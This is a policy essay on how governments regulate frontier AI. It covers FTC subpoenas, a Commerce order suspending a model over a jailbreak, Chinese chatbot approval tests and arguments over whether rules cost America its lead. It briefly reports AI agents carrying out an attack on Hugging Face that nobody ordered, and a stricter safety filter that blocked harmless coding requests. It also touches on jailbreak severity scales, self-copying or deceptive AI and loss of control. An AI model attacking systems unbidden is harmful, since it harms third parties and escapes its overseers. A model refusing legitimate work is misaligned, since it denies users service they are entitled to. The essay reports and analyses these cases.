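The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation began that summer, and the FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

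A subpoena only makes a company hand over information, but the FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any new AI law. A company that advertises safeguards it does not use may be deceiving its customers, so this authority may let the federal government enforce promises that carry no penalty of their own. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models. Those burdens may be appropriate for a company accused of breaking its word, but they would be harder to justify if officials chose their targets for other reasons, since an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

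### Ownership

A government that owns part of a company can influence it without issuing orders. In China, state bodies hold "golden shares" in leading technology firms. These are small stakes with special rights, such as a board seat. In 2021, a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. An official on the board hears of plans early and can object in private, so there may never be a public order for the company to challenge. The arrangement can hurt the company abroad, where customers and governments may suspect that the state can direct it or obtain its data.

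American proposals have mostly had other aims. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50 per cent stake in the frontier developers, held in a national fund. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists it among measures to redistribute the gains from AI. Depending on the voting rights, such a stake could also give the government a great deal of control. It would create a conflict of interest, because the government would lose money whenever its safety rules slowed the industry down.

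The most extreme proposal is for the state to build advanced AI itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how this might happen without nationalising any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the computing power for its own project, private developers could no longer train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act would allow this without the approval of Congress or the courts, but Hegseth's threat in February showed that officials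 are willing to consider using it against an AI company.

A state project would have better protection against foreign spies, which private companies may be unable to provide alone. It would also remove commercial competition at home. But the same officials would both run the project and judge whether it was safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a board of technical experts with power from Congress to veto the training of new models, fixed danger thresholds at which work must stop, and a formal channel for staff to dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the project is a good idea.

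### How these measures compare with general rules

The main advantage of acting against a single company is speed. Lutnick's order took effect the same day, while even a quick law like SB 53 takes months, which is too slow if a model turns out to be dangerous after its release. The government can also undo an order quickly and negotiate the details with engineers who know the system.

Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, but the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the Defense Department's designation. It refused to suspend the designation in the meantime because it did not want to interfere with military purchasing during a war. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company facing such losses may give in even when it expects to win in court, so a government can get its way with a weak legal case.

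These measures are also hard to predict. No developer could tell from the June order how serious a jailbreak had to be before Commerce would act. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier models, since none can resist every jailbreak. It is now working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale covers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could publish the technical features that worry it, so that developers could tell whether their own models raised the same concerns.

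Secrecy and discretion make abuse easier. The order came three months after the supply chain designation, and Just Security noted that this led some people to suspect the government was punishing Anthropic again. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against this, since it suggests that officials were worried about powerful hacking models in general. But the government made a polite request to OpenAI before its launch, while it gave Anthropic an order with immediate effect. The difference could reflect the Amazon report, Fable 5 already being on sale, or hostility to Anthropic. The public has too little information to tell, which is an argument for publishing the reasons for such orders.

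A general law could keep most of the speed of an order aimed at a single company. It could let officials suspend a dangerous model immediately, but require them to publish their reasons and a judge to review the decision within days. Anthropic asked for something similar in its statement of 12 June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by statute.

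### Control and the trust of foreign customers

The June order was meant to keep a powerful American technology from rivals, but it also gave those rivals a selling point. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as available regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers worldwide to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

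Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to American policy and conclude that the order did lasting damage to trust. The first claim needs some qualification, because large models take time to train and Z.ai and Rio must already have had theirs. The order may still have changed the marketing and perhaps the release dates. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. They were writing less than three weeks after the order, so it cannot explain much of that rise. The figures do show that customers have alternatives, but it is unknown how many have left because of the order.

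The damage is likely to be greatest when a good substitute exists and the customer cannot predict the next interruption. Even if a foreign bank that uses Claude never hacks anyone, it cannot stop a researcher at Amazon from finding a jailbreak. The bank may keep a Chinese or European model ready in case Washington acts again, or move its most important work to a model it runs on its own computers. The order can also hurt the developer at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them will be American citizens by now, so the order would not have shut them all out, but a company that cannot let some of its best engineers use its best model will fall behind.

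The argument for acting anyway is that some harm cannot be undone. If a hostile intelligence service had used Fable 5 for two weeks to find unknown flaws in power grids and banks, it would still have known about those flaws after the safeguards were restored. Losing service for 18 days is a small harm by comparison, even if the alarm was false. Officials who have an hour to decide, and who cannot yet tell a minor jailbreak from a major one, may reasonably choose to act because they can reverse that decision if it proves mistaken.

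This argument is strongest when the model can do something that rivals cannot get elsewhere. It is much weaker if a Chinese model can do the same, because the order then drives away the American company's customers without denying its rivals anything. The argument also justifies a short suspension better than a long one, because within days testers could have compared Fable 5 with the models already on the market, and the government could have narrowed the order to hacking tasks or to users in the countries it was worried about.

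Washington also loses some influence when customers leave American AI companies. The government could stop the use of Fable 5 in an afternoon, but it cannot stop a customer in São Paulo from using a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

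## The case that domestic rules hand the lead to rivals

The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks wrote on X that America was "tying itself in knots". He was referring to bans on new data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he added, because other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". Sacks, a technology investor, still co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers and has much influence over AI policy, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

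In September, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that the United States should stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", a line that the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes with approval. Vance also said in the speech that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

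None of them opposes every rule. Trump accepts that "we can put guardrails" on AI, and Sacks wants to deal with risks "in a targeted way". They agree that the default should be what Sacks calls "permissionless innovation", under which companies may build and release what they like until somebody shows that a particular product does harm.

### The argument step by step

Put together, these statements make an argument with five premises:

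1. Rules take time or money from developers.
2. Foreign rivals do not bear the same burden.
3. Small delays matter, because an advantage in AI builds on itself.
4. The country that leads in AI gains military and economic power.
5. A rival's leadership would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

It follows that a country in the lead should burden its companies as little as possible. The first three premises are about how much a rule raises the chance of losing the lead (Δp). The other two are about how much harm the loss would do (H), compared with the harm the rule prevents (B). The rule is a mistake if Δp × H is greater than B. If losing the lead would be a hundred times as bad as the harm the rule prevents, the rule is a mistake once it adds more than one percentage point to the chance of losing. People who make this argument talk mostly about H. But a three-day test may barely raise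 Δp, so the argument can work against some rules and not others.

**Rules take time or money.** The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, complains in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. A rule affects the lead only if it takes resources that would otherwise have gone into better models. A ban on data centres clearly does this, since it takes away compute. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, had such obstacles in mind in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation that attributes many of the biggest barriers to progress to regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. A duty to publish a safety framework is a much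 weaker example, because the leading developers were already publishing them. The premise fails for any rule that only requires what companies would have done anyway.

**Rivals do not bear the same burden.** ITIF writes that China's state-backed companies "operate under no comparable burden at home". Some supporters of the argument don't go so far. In *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026), two advisers at the law firm Dentons, admit that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". The premise could still hold if Chinese rules mostly govern what a chatbot may say and do little to slow the training of new models, but not if Chinese regulators held up releases for as long as American ones did.

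The argument would also fail if the American and Chinese governments adopted the same rules. Trump seemed to reject this in September, when he told the United Nations that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). But on 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. Neither government has given much more detail, so American companies can't yet assume that their Chinese rivals will face equal limits.

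**Small delays matter.** Sacks warned in June that the United States could lose the race if it set up "an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before they can be sold. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." A one-off delay does lasting damage to such a lead only if the leader's advantages accumulate, for example because a better model brings in more customers, whose payments buy more chips, or because it helps engineers build the next model.

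Each month also matters more when progress is faster. If the capability of models doubles every year, it grows by about 6 per cent a month, compared with about 19 per cent if it doubles every four months. So Sacks's warning becomes more serious as AI speeds up its own development, although Amodei cites the same acceleration as a reason to slow down.

Kimi K3 fits this premise poorly, though Sacks presents it as proof of the danger. Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, yet one of them came close to the frontier. If followers can catch up like that, leads don't compound much, and the United States could also regain a lead it had lost. The premise is strongest if there is some threshold, such as AI that can do research without human help, beyond which the leader keeps widening its lead and can't be caught. A single month might then be decisive. Nobody knows whether such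 a threshold exists or where it is.

**Leadership brings power.** David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made this case to a Senate committee. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) pointed to Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in one night, and to Ukraine's drone attack on aircraft deep inside Russia. He does not claim that either operation depended on a frontier model. An army may gain more from putting last year's model into every unit than from having the best model. If power comes mainly from wide use, a lead of a few months matters less than the argument assumes, and rules about using AI in factories and hospitals may matter more than tests of frontier models.

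**A rival's leadership would be worse.** In a 2023 essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". His reason was that China's government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad. Feith similarly fears that a state could use AI with voice recordings, biometric scans, location data and purchase records to track and coerce people individually, which no twentieth-century dictator could do.

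The strength of this argument depends on the harm the rule prevents. Someone who shares Feith's view of Beijing will easily accept the premise when the rule prevents unfair hiring decisions. The premise is much harder to accept when the rule reduces the risk of losing control of AI, because a loss of control would hurt Americans whichever country built the system. Supporters of the argument therefore tend to deny that the risk is serious. Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax". Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI has no goals and is no more likely to decide to kill people than a toaster is.

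The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can carry out a complicated attack nobody ordered, though it does not show that an AI system wants anything. In June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack, Sacks said he saw "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, but added that "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it".

### Four versions of the fear

People who make this argument fear losing different things, so a rule that is dangerous under one version of it can be harmless under another.

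Sacks's remark about an FDA for AI is about the capability frontier. In this version of the argument, rules that hold back research or training do the most damage, and a rule that only delays public release does less.

Others worry more about losing foreign customers to cheap open-weight models. ITIF cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Chinese language models rose from 3 to 13 per cent of the world market in the two months after DeepSeek released R1, with the largest gains in developing countries. Delaying a release does more harm here, because a customer who chooses a Chinese model in the meantime may stay with it. But these customers come largely for low prices and downloadable weights, and lighter regulation would not by itself make American companies offer either. ITIF objects mainly to foreign rules. It complains that the EU's Digital Markets Act covers five American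 companies and only one Chinese service, which the American government would have to take up with the EU.

Richardson and Tanenblatt worry about start-ups. Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed, and a three-person company that makes a tool for screening job applicants has the same basic duties as a company with a thousand employees. A fixed cost of $100,000 is a tenth of the revenue of a firm that earns $1 million, but negligible for one that earns $50 billion. The law may therefore protect large companies from new competitors. This affects the contest with China only if small companies matter to the national lead. They may, since OpenAI and Anthropic were once small. However, the frontier laws of California and New York put most of their duties on large developers, so the worry applies mainly to laws about uses of AI, such as hiring.

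Opponents of regulation also fear that modest rules will expand. Sacks warned of "bureaucratic controls" driven by hysteria and by companies seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He was probably referring in part to Anthropic's proposal to let the government block unsafe models, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue. ITIF cites the EU's Digital Markets Act as an example of expansion, because the law's first review has widened to consider whether it should cover cloud computing.

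But governments also loosen rules. Trump shortened the period for voluntary tests, New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed rules on high-risk AI that ITIF had expected to apply from August 2026. This version of the argument is hard to test because its supporters can admit that the current rule is harmless. They would need to show that weak rules make strict ones more likely. Weak rules could also make strict ones less likely, since a disaster in a country with no rules could lead frightened legislators to pass very strict ones.

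### Fifty state laws or one national law

Trump's December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes three complaints about state laws. The first is that fifty different regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. The second is that some laws may force models to give false answers, a claim the order makes about Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". The third is that some states regulate business beyond their borders.

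The first complaint is the main argument for a single national law. States define terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "high-risk systems" differently, so a company has to analyse the same product separately for each state. In Richardson and Tanenblatt's example, a hiring tool that passes California's bias tests and meets its four-year record-keeping requirement still needs a separate impact assessment for Colorado and an independent audit for New York City. Several mild laws can therefore cost more to comply with than one strict law. Richardson and Tanenblatt argue that Chinese companies have the advantage of a single national framework, even if it is demanding.

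A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so it may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's law everywhere. Critics complain that California legislators then in effect make policy for people in Texas, who cannot vote them out.

The argument that companies can't comply with a different set of rules in each state is a good one for hiring tools but weaker for frontier models. When Trump signed the order against state AI laws, he said companies could not be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get a model approved, and in May 2026 Axios observed that state laws on frontier safety had started to mirror one another. Of the more than 1,200 AI bills that states introduced in 2025, at least 145 became law, according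 to Richardson and Tanenblatt.

The argument also favours a uniform law, but not necessarily a light one, since a strict national law would end the differences between states just as well. Trump's order asks for a "minimally burdensome" standard, and to justify that, its supporters have to return to the claim that rules endanger the American lead. The order also tells the Justice Department to challenge state laws before any national standard exists, which could leave companies with fewer rules overall.

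### Selling chips to China

Some of the people who say that every month counts also favour selling China advanced chips. According to Feith, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and in December approved the H200, which is far better than anything China can make in large numbers. If a month of testing endangers the American lead, supplying China with compute would seem to endanger it too. Sacks lists a "pro-export" policy among the things America needs to win. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reports that he rejected criticism from advocates of a harder line, saying "I consider myself to be a China hawk".

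Supporters of the sales reply that they keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their software for those chips, which makes switching expensive. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on improving its own chips and later sell those abroad. Turkel, in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, similarly argues that very strict controls push allies and other foreign markets towards non-American suppliers and deprive American chipmakers of money for research. But Turkel wanted tighter enforcement against China itself. The supporters' argument holds for China only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on American technology.

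Feith doubts that it will. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American export controls, and its drive for self-reliance predates the recent chip controls. By April 2026 China had not received any H200s. Feith thinks this may be partly because some officials want Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and Washington cannot make China dependent on chips that China declines to buy. Chinese chipmakers have gained ground in their home market since the controls began, which is evidence against Feith's view, but that market is short of chips. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1 or 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

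It is possible to support light rules at home without supporting chip sales to China. Feith favors a light touch for American companies and strict controls on exports, and sees no contradiction, since "we would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union". Someone who mainly fears losing foreign markets can consistently support both light rules and chip sales. That combination is harder to defend for someone who fears losing the lead in AI capability, who would have to show that China's dependence on American chips is worth more to the United States than the compute is worth to China.

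## The case that a country can regulate and still lead

When Trump said in May 2026 that he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead, Sheehan responded that China had had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world for about four years, and that its companies had largely caught up with American ones in that time. Sheehan concludes that capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than regulation, which gets so much attention because it is the part that governments can control.

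Graylin and Rosenwasser also call it a fallacy that domestic rules hold a country back. They think good rules can even help it compete, because AI spreads faster through an economy when people trust it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, argues without relying on China's example that a government can pick measures that make AI safer and cost developers almost nothing.

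These three answers to the light-touch argument treat Δp, the amount by which a rule raises the chance of losing the lead, differently. Sheehan thinks it is small compared with the effects of money, people and chips. Winter and Bullock look for rules that keep it close to zero. Graylin and Rosenwasser think it can be negative, meaning that a rule can make losing the lead less likely. None of them defends every rule. Sheehan sees "plenty of bad ideas" that would overload companies with paperwork, and Graylin and Rosenwasser treat Europe's shortage of frontier developers as a warning about over-regulation.

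### China's rules since 2021

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), started by regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which video or news story a person sees next. Its 2021 rules barred excessive price discrimination and protected workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) explained. They also led platforms to add a switch to turn off personalised recommendations. Other clauses, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

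The same rules created the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies describe how their algorithms work. A company had ten working days after launching a service to file, so the registry could not delay a launch. In 2022 the CAC extended the registry to "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. Companies now had to label such material and ensure it did not violate people's rights to their own likeness or harm the "nation's image", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

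The generative AI measures of July 2023 have had by far the most effect. Their main purpose is to stop chatbots from telling the public things the censors forbid, and they made the registry much more demanding. In March 2025 regulators added a general labelling rule, which took effect that September and requires AI-generated content to carry a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata. The government has since turned to job losses and the psychological harm that chatbots can do to users.

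China still has no single national law on AI. On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" one, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. The official also promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, which would cover much more than what a chatbot may say.

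### How a chatbot gets approved

The 2023 measures repeat the registry's old wording almost exactly, but officials apply them very differently. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes the procedure from interviews that this pseudonymous writer held with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. Companies first complete the ordinary registration, which is largely a formality. If the product is a chatbot or image generator for the public, a second and much harder filing follows:

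1. The developer screens its training data. It may not use any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then check at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96 per cent of them must be clean.
2. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and copyright infringement. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
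3. The developer tests what the model refuses to discuss. The model must turn down at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The permitted questions cover China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing to talk about China.
4. The developer sends the authorities its own assessment, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. It also opens accounts through which officials can try the model.
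5. The officials, or possibly contractors working for them, run their own tests. If they are dissatisfied, the developer adjusts the model and tries again.

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set the thresholds in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with the same question bank size and 5 per cent limit took effect in November 2025, according to the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but officials often ask for more than it does. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, reports that NetEase, a technology company that sells help with compliance, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

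Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang described it as little more than registration, while Sheehan called it closer to licensing, because officials withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. Chinese officials can try a model before the public does and keep it offline for as long as they like, a power that Trump's June order expressly does not create.

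The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan. It accepted another 446 in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The procedure does not stop companies from launching products. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, so the total leaves out every company that gave up or never applied.

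According to Sheehan, some companies did give up on generative AI after seeing the requirements and turned to industrial uses of AI, while others waited several months for an answer after the measures took effect. Tech Jacks Solutions still puts the wait at three to six months for a company's own model and two to three months for a product built on a model the CAC has already accepted. Even the shorter wait is at least twice the 30 days that Trump requests in his order.

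ITIF's claim that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home is therefore wrong about public chatbots, but it is closer to the truth about research. A Chinese developer waiting for approval can keep training its next model, and Bit Wise suggests that some may launch abroad first or focus on business customers, because the rules for serving them are lighter. The requirement to screen training data does affect development, though, and Alibaba has asked the government to relax it and rely more on checking models' output. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argues that companies can simply hide the data they should not have used.

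### Small, fast and flexible

Sheehan thinks Chinese companies coped partly because of how the government wrote its rules. Officials describe their method as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They quickly issue a narrow rule for one problem and reuse the tools from the last rule, as they did with the registry. They leave the details to technical standards, which they can revise without amending the rule.

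Companies help write those standards. Baidu, Ant Group and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei all helped draft the TC260 document. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* notes that an early draft would have required developers to get users' permission before training on what those users typed, but the final version requires only an easy way to opt out. Regulators also learn from this contact. According to Sheehan, they had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and years of designing tests and reading the results have made their enforcement quicker and more reasonable.

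Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as an American example of regulation without this flexibility. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and legislators would have had to pass a new bill to change that figure. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update such definitions, though they admit that this gives unelected officials more power.

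Flexibility also makes the rules hard to predict. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the filing procedure kept changing and that officials might treat two companies differently. A Chinese company has little choice but to accept this, whereas an American company can sue, as Anthropic did. The United States could copy the narrow rules and the regular meetings between officials and engineers more easily than Chinese regulators' discretion.

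### When Beijing loosens and tightens

Chinese regulation has also varied in strictness, and the timing matters for Sheehan's argument. Singer and Sheehan link the tough period from 2020 to 2022 to confidence in China's technology and its economy. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. Regulators felt able to put control first, and they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

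After ChatGPT's release, and with the economy in trouble, the Chinese government softened its draft of the generative AI measures, gave the growth-minded NDRC a larger part in AI policy, and put off a comprehensive AI law. A leading Chinese AI scholar summed up the mood in the title of an article, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

The government tightened control again after DeepSeek's success. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening the company's potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports. In September 2026 the minister of state security called for quickly creating a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The revival of the national AI law fits this pattern, but the NDRC is promoting it, so the law may be milder than the minister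 would like.

China therefore did much of its catching up while its government was loosening regulation. The remaining rules were still stricter than any in the United States. But Chinese leaders evidently believed that strictness slowed companies down, because they relaxed the rules when they wanted their companies to go faster.

### Why China caught up

China's record refutes the claim that a country with heavy rules cannot compete in AI, but it does not show that the rules didn't slow Chinese companies down. Suppose the companies took 24 months to catch up but would have taken 18 without the rules. An observer would see that China regulated and caught up, but could not see the six-month delay. Sheehan accepts part of this point, writing that regulation did not cause China's success and that Washington should not simply imitate Beijing.

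China had other advantages that could have outweighed the burden of regulation. It produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and American companies helped train some of its leaders in the field. WireScreen (2026) found that 16 of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI had worked at Microsoft, most of them at the research laboratory it opened in Beijing in 1998. Chinese developers also had American chips, despite the export controls, and some distilled American models.

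The Chinese government also keeps most Western competitors out of its home market. When the CAC held up a Chinese chatbot for four months, few of the company's customers at home could switch to ChatGPT. But if officials delay an American company's model, its customers can download a Chinese one the same day, so the company could lose more business from a delay of the same length.

China was also catching up, which is easier than leading because a follower can study or distil what the leader has already built. It has narrowed the gap under heavy rules but has not taken the lead. The United States is the closest test of whether a leader can regulate and stay ahead. American companies still have the strongest models under California's SB 53, but the law is too light and too recent for that to show much.

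Sheehan's case for the United States depends more on American companies' advantages than on China. They have far more capital and compute than Chinese companies, and Sheehan credits these with restoring some of the American lead over the past year. If that is right, the rules to worry about are those that cut off capital, talent or compute, such as the statewide moratorium on new data centres that New York's legislature passed in June 2026. Another example is the June export order, which would have kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the company's best models if it had lasted.

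### Rules on content and rules on catastrophe

Most of the American argument is about models that could help someone build a weapon or that could escape their developer's control, but Chinese officials have mainly been testing for other things. The 2024 TC260 document told developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it included no tests for any of these. The draft national standard that followed in May dropped the passage, as Bit Wise points out. The draft also didn't require testers to try to trick a model into misbehaving.

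The Communist Party can tolerate a 90 per cent pass mark for censorship, which lets a chatbot give a forbidden answer to one sensitive question in ten, partly because a chatbot talks to one person at a time. Singer and Sheehan note that such a slip threatens the party's control much less than a post that millions of people share. The same pass mark would be disastrous for biological weapons, because a model could meet it while giving one in ten would-be terrorists a working recipe.

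In one respect, this makes China's experience more encouraging for Americans who want safety rules. China's content rules apply to hundreds of products and almost any subject a user might raise, and the list of forbidden subjects keeps changing. Tests for catastrophic risks would apply to only a handful of companies and a short list of dangerous abilities. If Chinese developers could live with the content rules, American developers, who are much richer, can probably live with the tests.

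But content rules rarely take away what makes a model valuable. A Chinese model that will not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests can still write software as well as before. The abilities that create catastrophic risks are often the same ones that make a model valuable, which is why Fable 5's stricter filter also blocked harmless coding requests. A rule that limited those abilities, or stopped a company from training a model with them, could hold the company back far more than a Chinese filing does.

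China's record is good evidence about pre-release review, registration and record-keeping, but not about rules that hold back capabilities, which China has not tried on any scale. Chinese officials could, however, add tests for dangerous abilities without building a new system, because they already get access to public chatbots before launch and can keep them offline. American officials would first have to obtain the power to block a release.

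### Trust and adoption

Rules could plausibly speed up the use of AI in some markets. A hospital, for example, cannot easily check a developer's claims about its model and may refuse to buy it until someone independent has. Sheehan makes this point about the American proposals, many of which would only verify what companies say about themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that a country's success will depend on how widely and safely it uses AI, and that a government that refuses to regulate therefore gives up a competitive advantage.

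China's figures are at least consistent with this. By December 2025 the country had 602 million users of generative AI, about 2.4 times as many as a year earlier and more than 42 per cent of the population (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*). But DeepSeek's release of R1 at the start of 2025, and the rush by local governments and state-owned companies to adopt it, probably explain the growth better than the filing rules do. Much of what the CAC tests for protects the party from the public, and that seems unlikely to make people trust a chatbot more.

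Regulation also does not seem to explain why cheap, downloadable Chinese models are popular abroad. To test properly whether regulation speeds adoption by building trust, someone would have to compare similar buyers, such as hospitals in two American states with different rules, and see which adopted AI faster. Until then, it is reasonable to hope that regulation builds trust, but the case for regulation should not depend on it.

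### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock avoid most of these difficulties by asking for much less than China does. They want governments to hold back from heavy regulation for now and to build the ability to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality", because it keeps as many options open as possible. The essay starts from four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
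- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their risks.
- A technology of such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building a competent regulator takes years.

A government that waits for clear proof of danger will have to act in a hurry, with too few experts and too little information. Winter and Bullock would start by requiring developers to publish their safety policies and to give officials more sensitive information in private. They would add outside audits, more government testing and better pay for technical staff. They would also protect employees who report a serious danger even when no law has been broken, which SB 53 does only for some staff. They think governments should spend almost without limit on the plan. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost and developers very little.

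Winter and Bullock's best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They say the rule would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of running the safety tests described in the email, but the leading developers run such tests anyway. The burden would grow if officials began to demand particular tests, and Winter and Bullock concede that badly designed reporting requirements could hurt innovation.

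Some of these measures could protect the American lead by making model weights harder to steal. Winter and Bullock want the federal government to write detailed security standards for AI companies and make them a condition of federal grants and contracts. Tight security can slow researchers down, but a company loses far more of its lead if its weights are stolen.

People who favour light regulation can object that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept the risk and rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the regulators. They also chose not to recommend broader emergency powers, citing the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as one reason. Their reply is more convincing for hiring and information-gathering than it would be for a power to block models, because officials can do little damage with only a well-informed staff.

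The other side objects that well-informed officials cannot stop a dangerous model without the power to do so. Winter and Bullock oppose a licensing system that would allow only models already proven safe, partly because governments have been so bad at predicting where a technology will go. But they accept that preparation will no longer be enough if serious dangers appear. They suggest, among other things, an "if-then" rule that Congress could pass now but that would take effect only if a specified event occurred. Legislators would have to agree on that event in advance. The essay appeared in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face became public. By September, Amodei thought the time for preparation alone had passed.

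## The case for slowing down at home while holding rivals back

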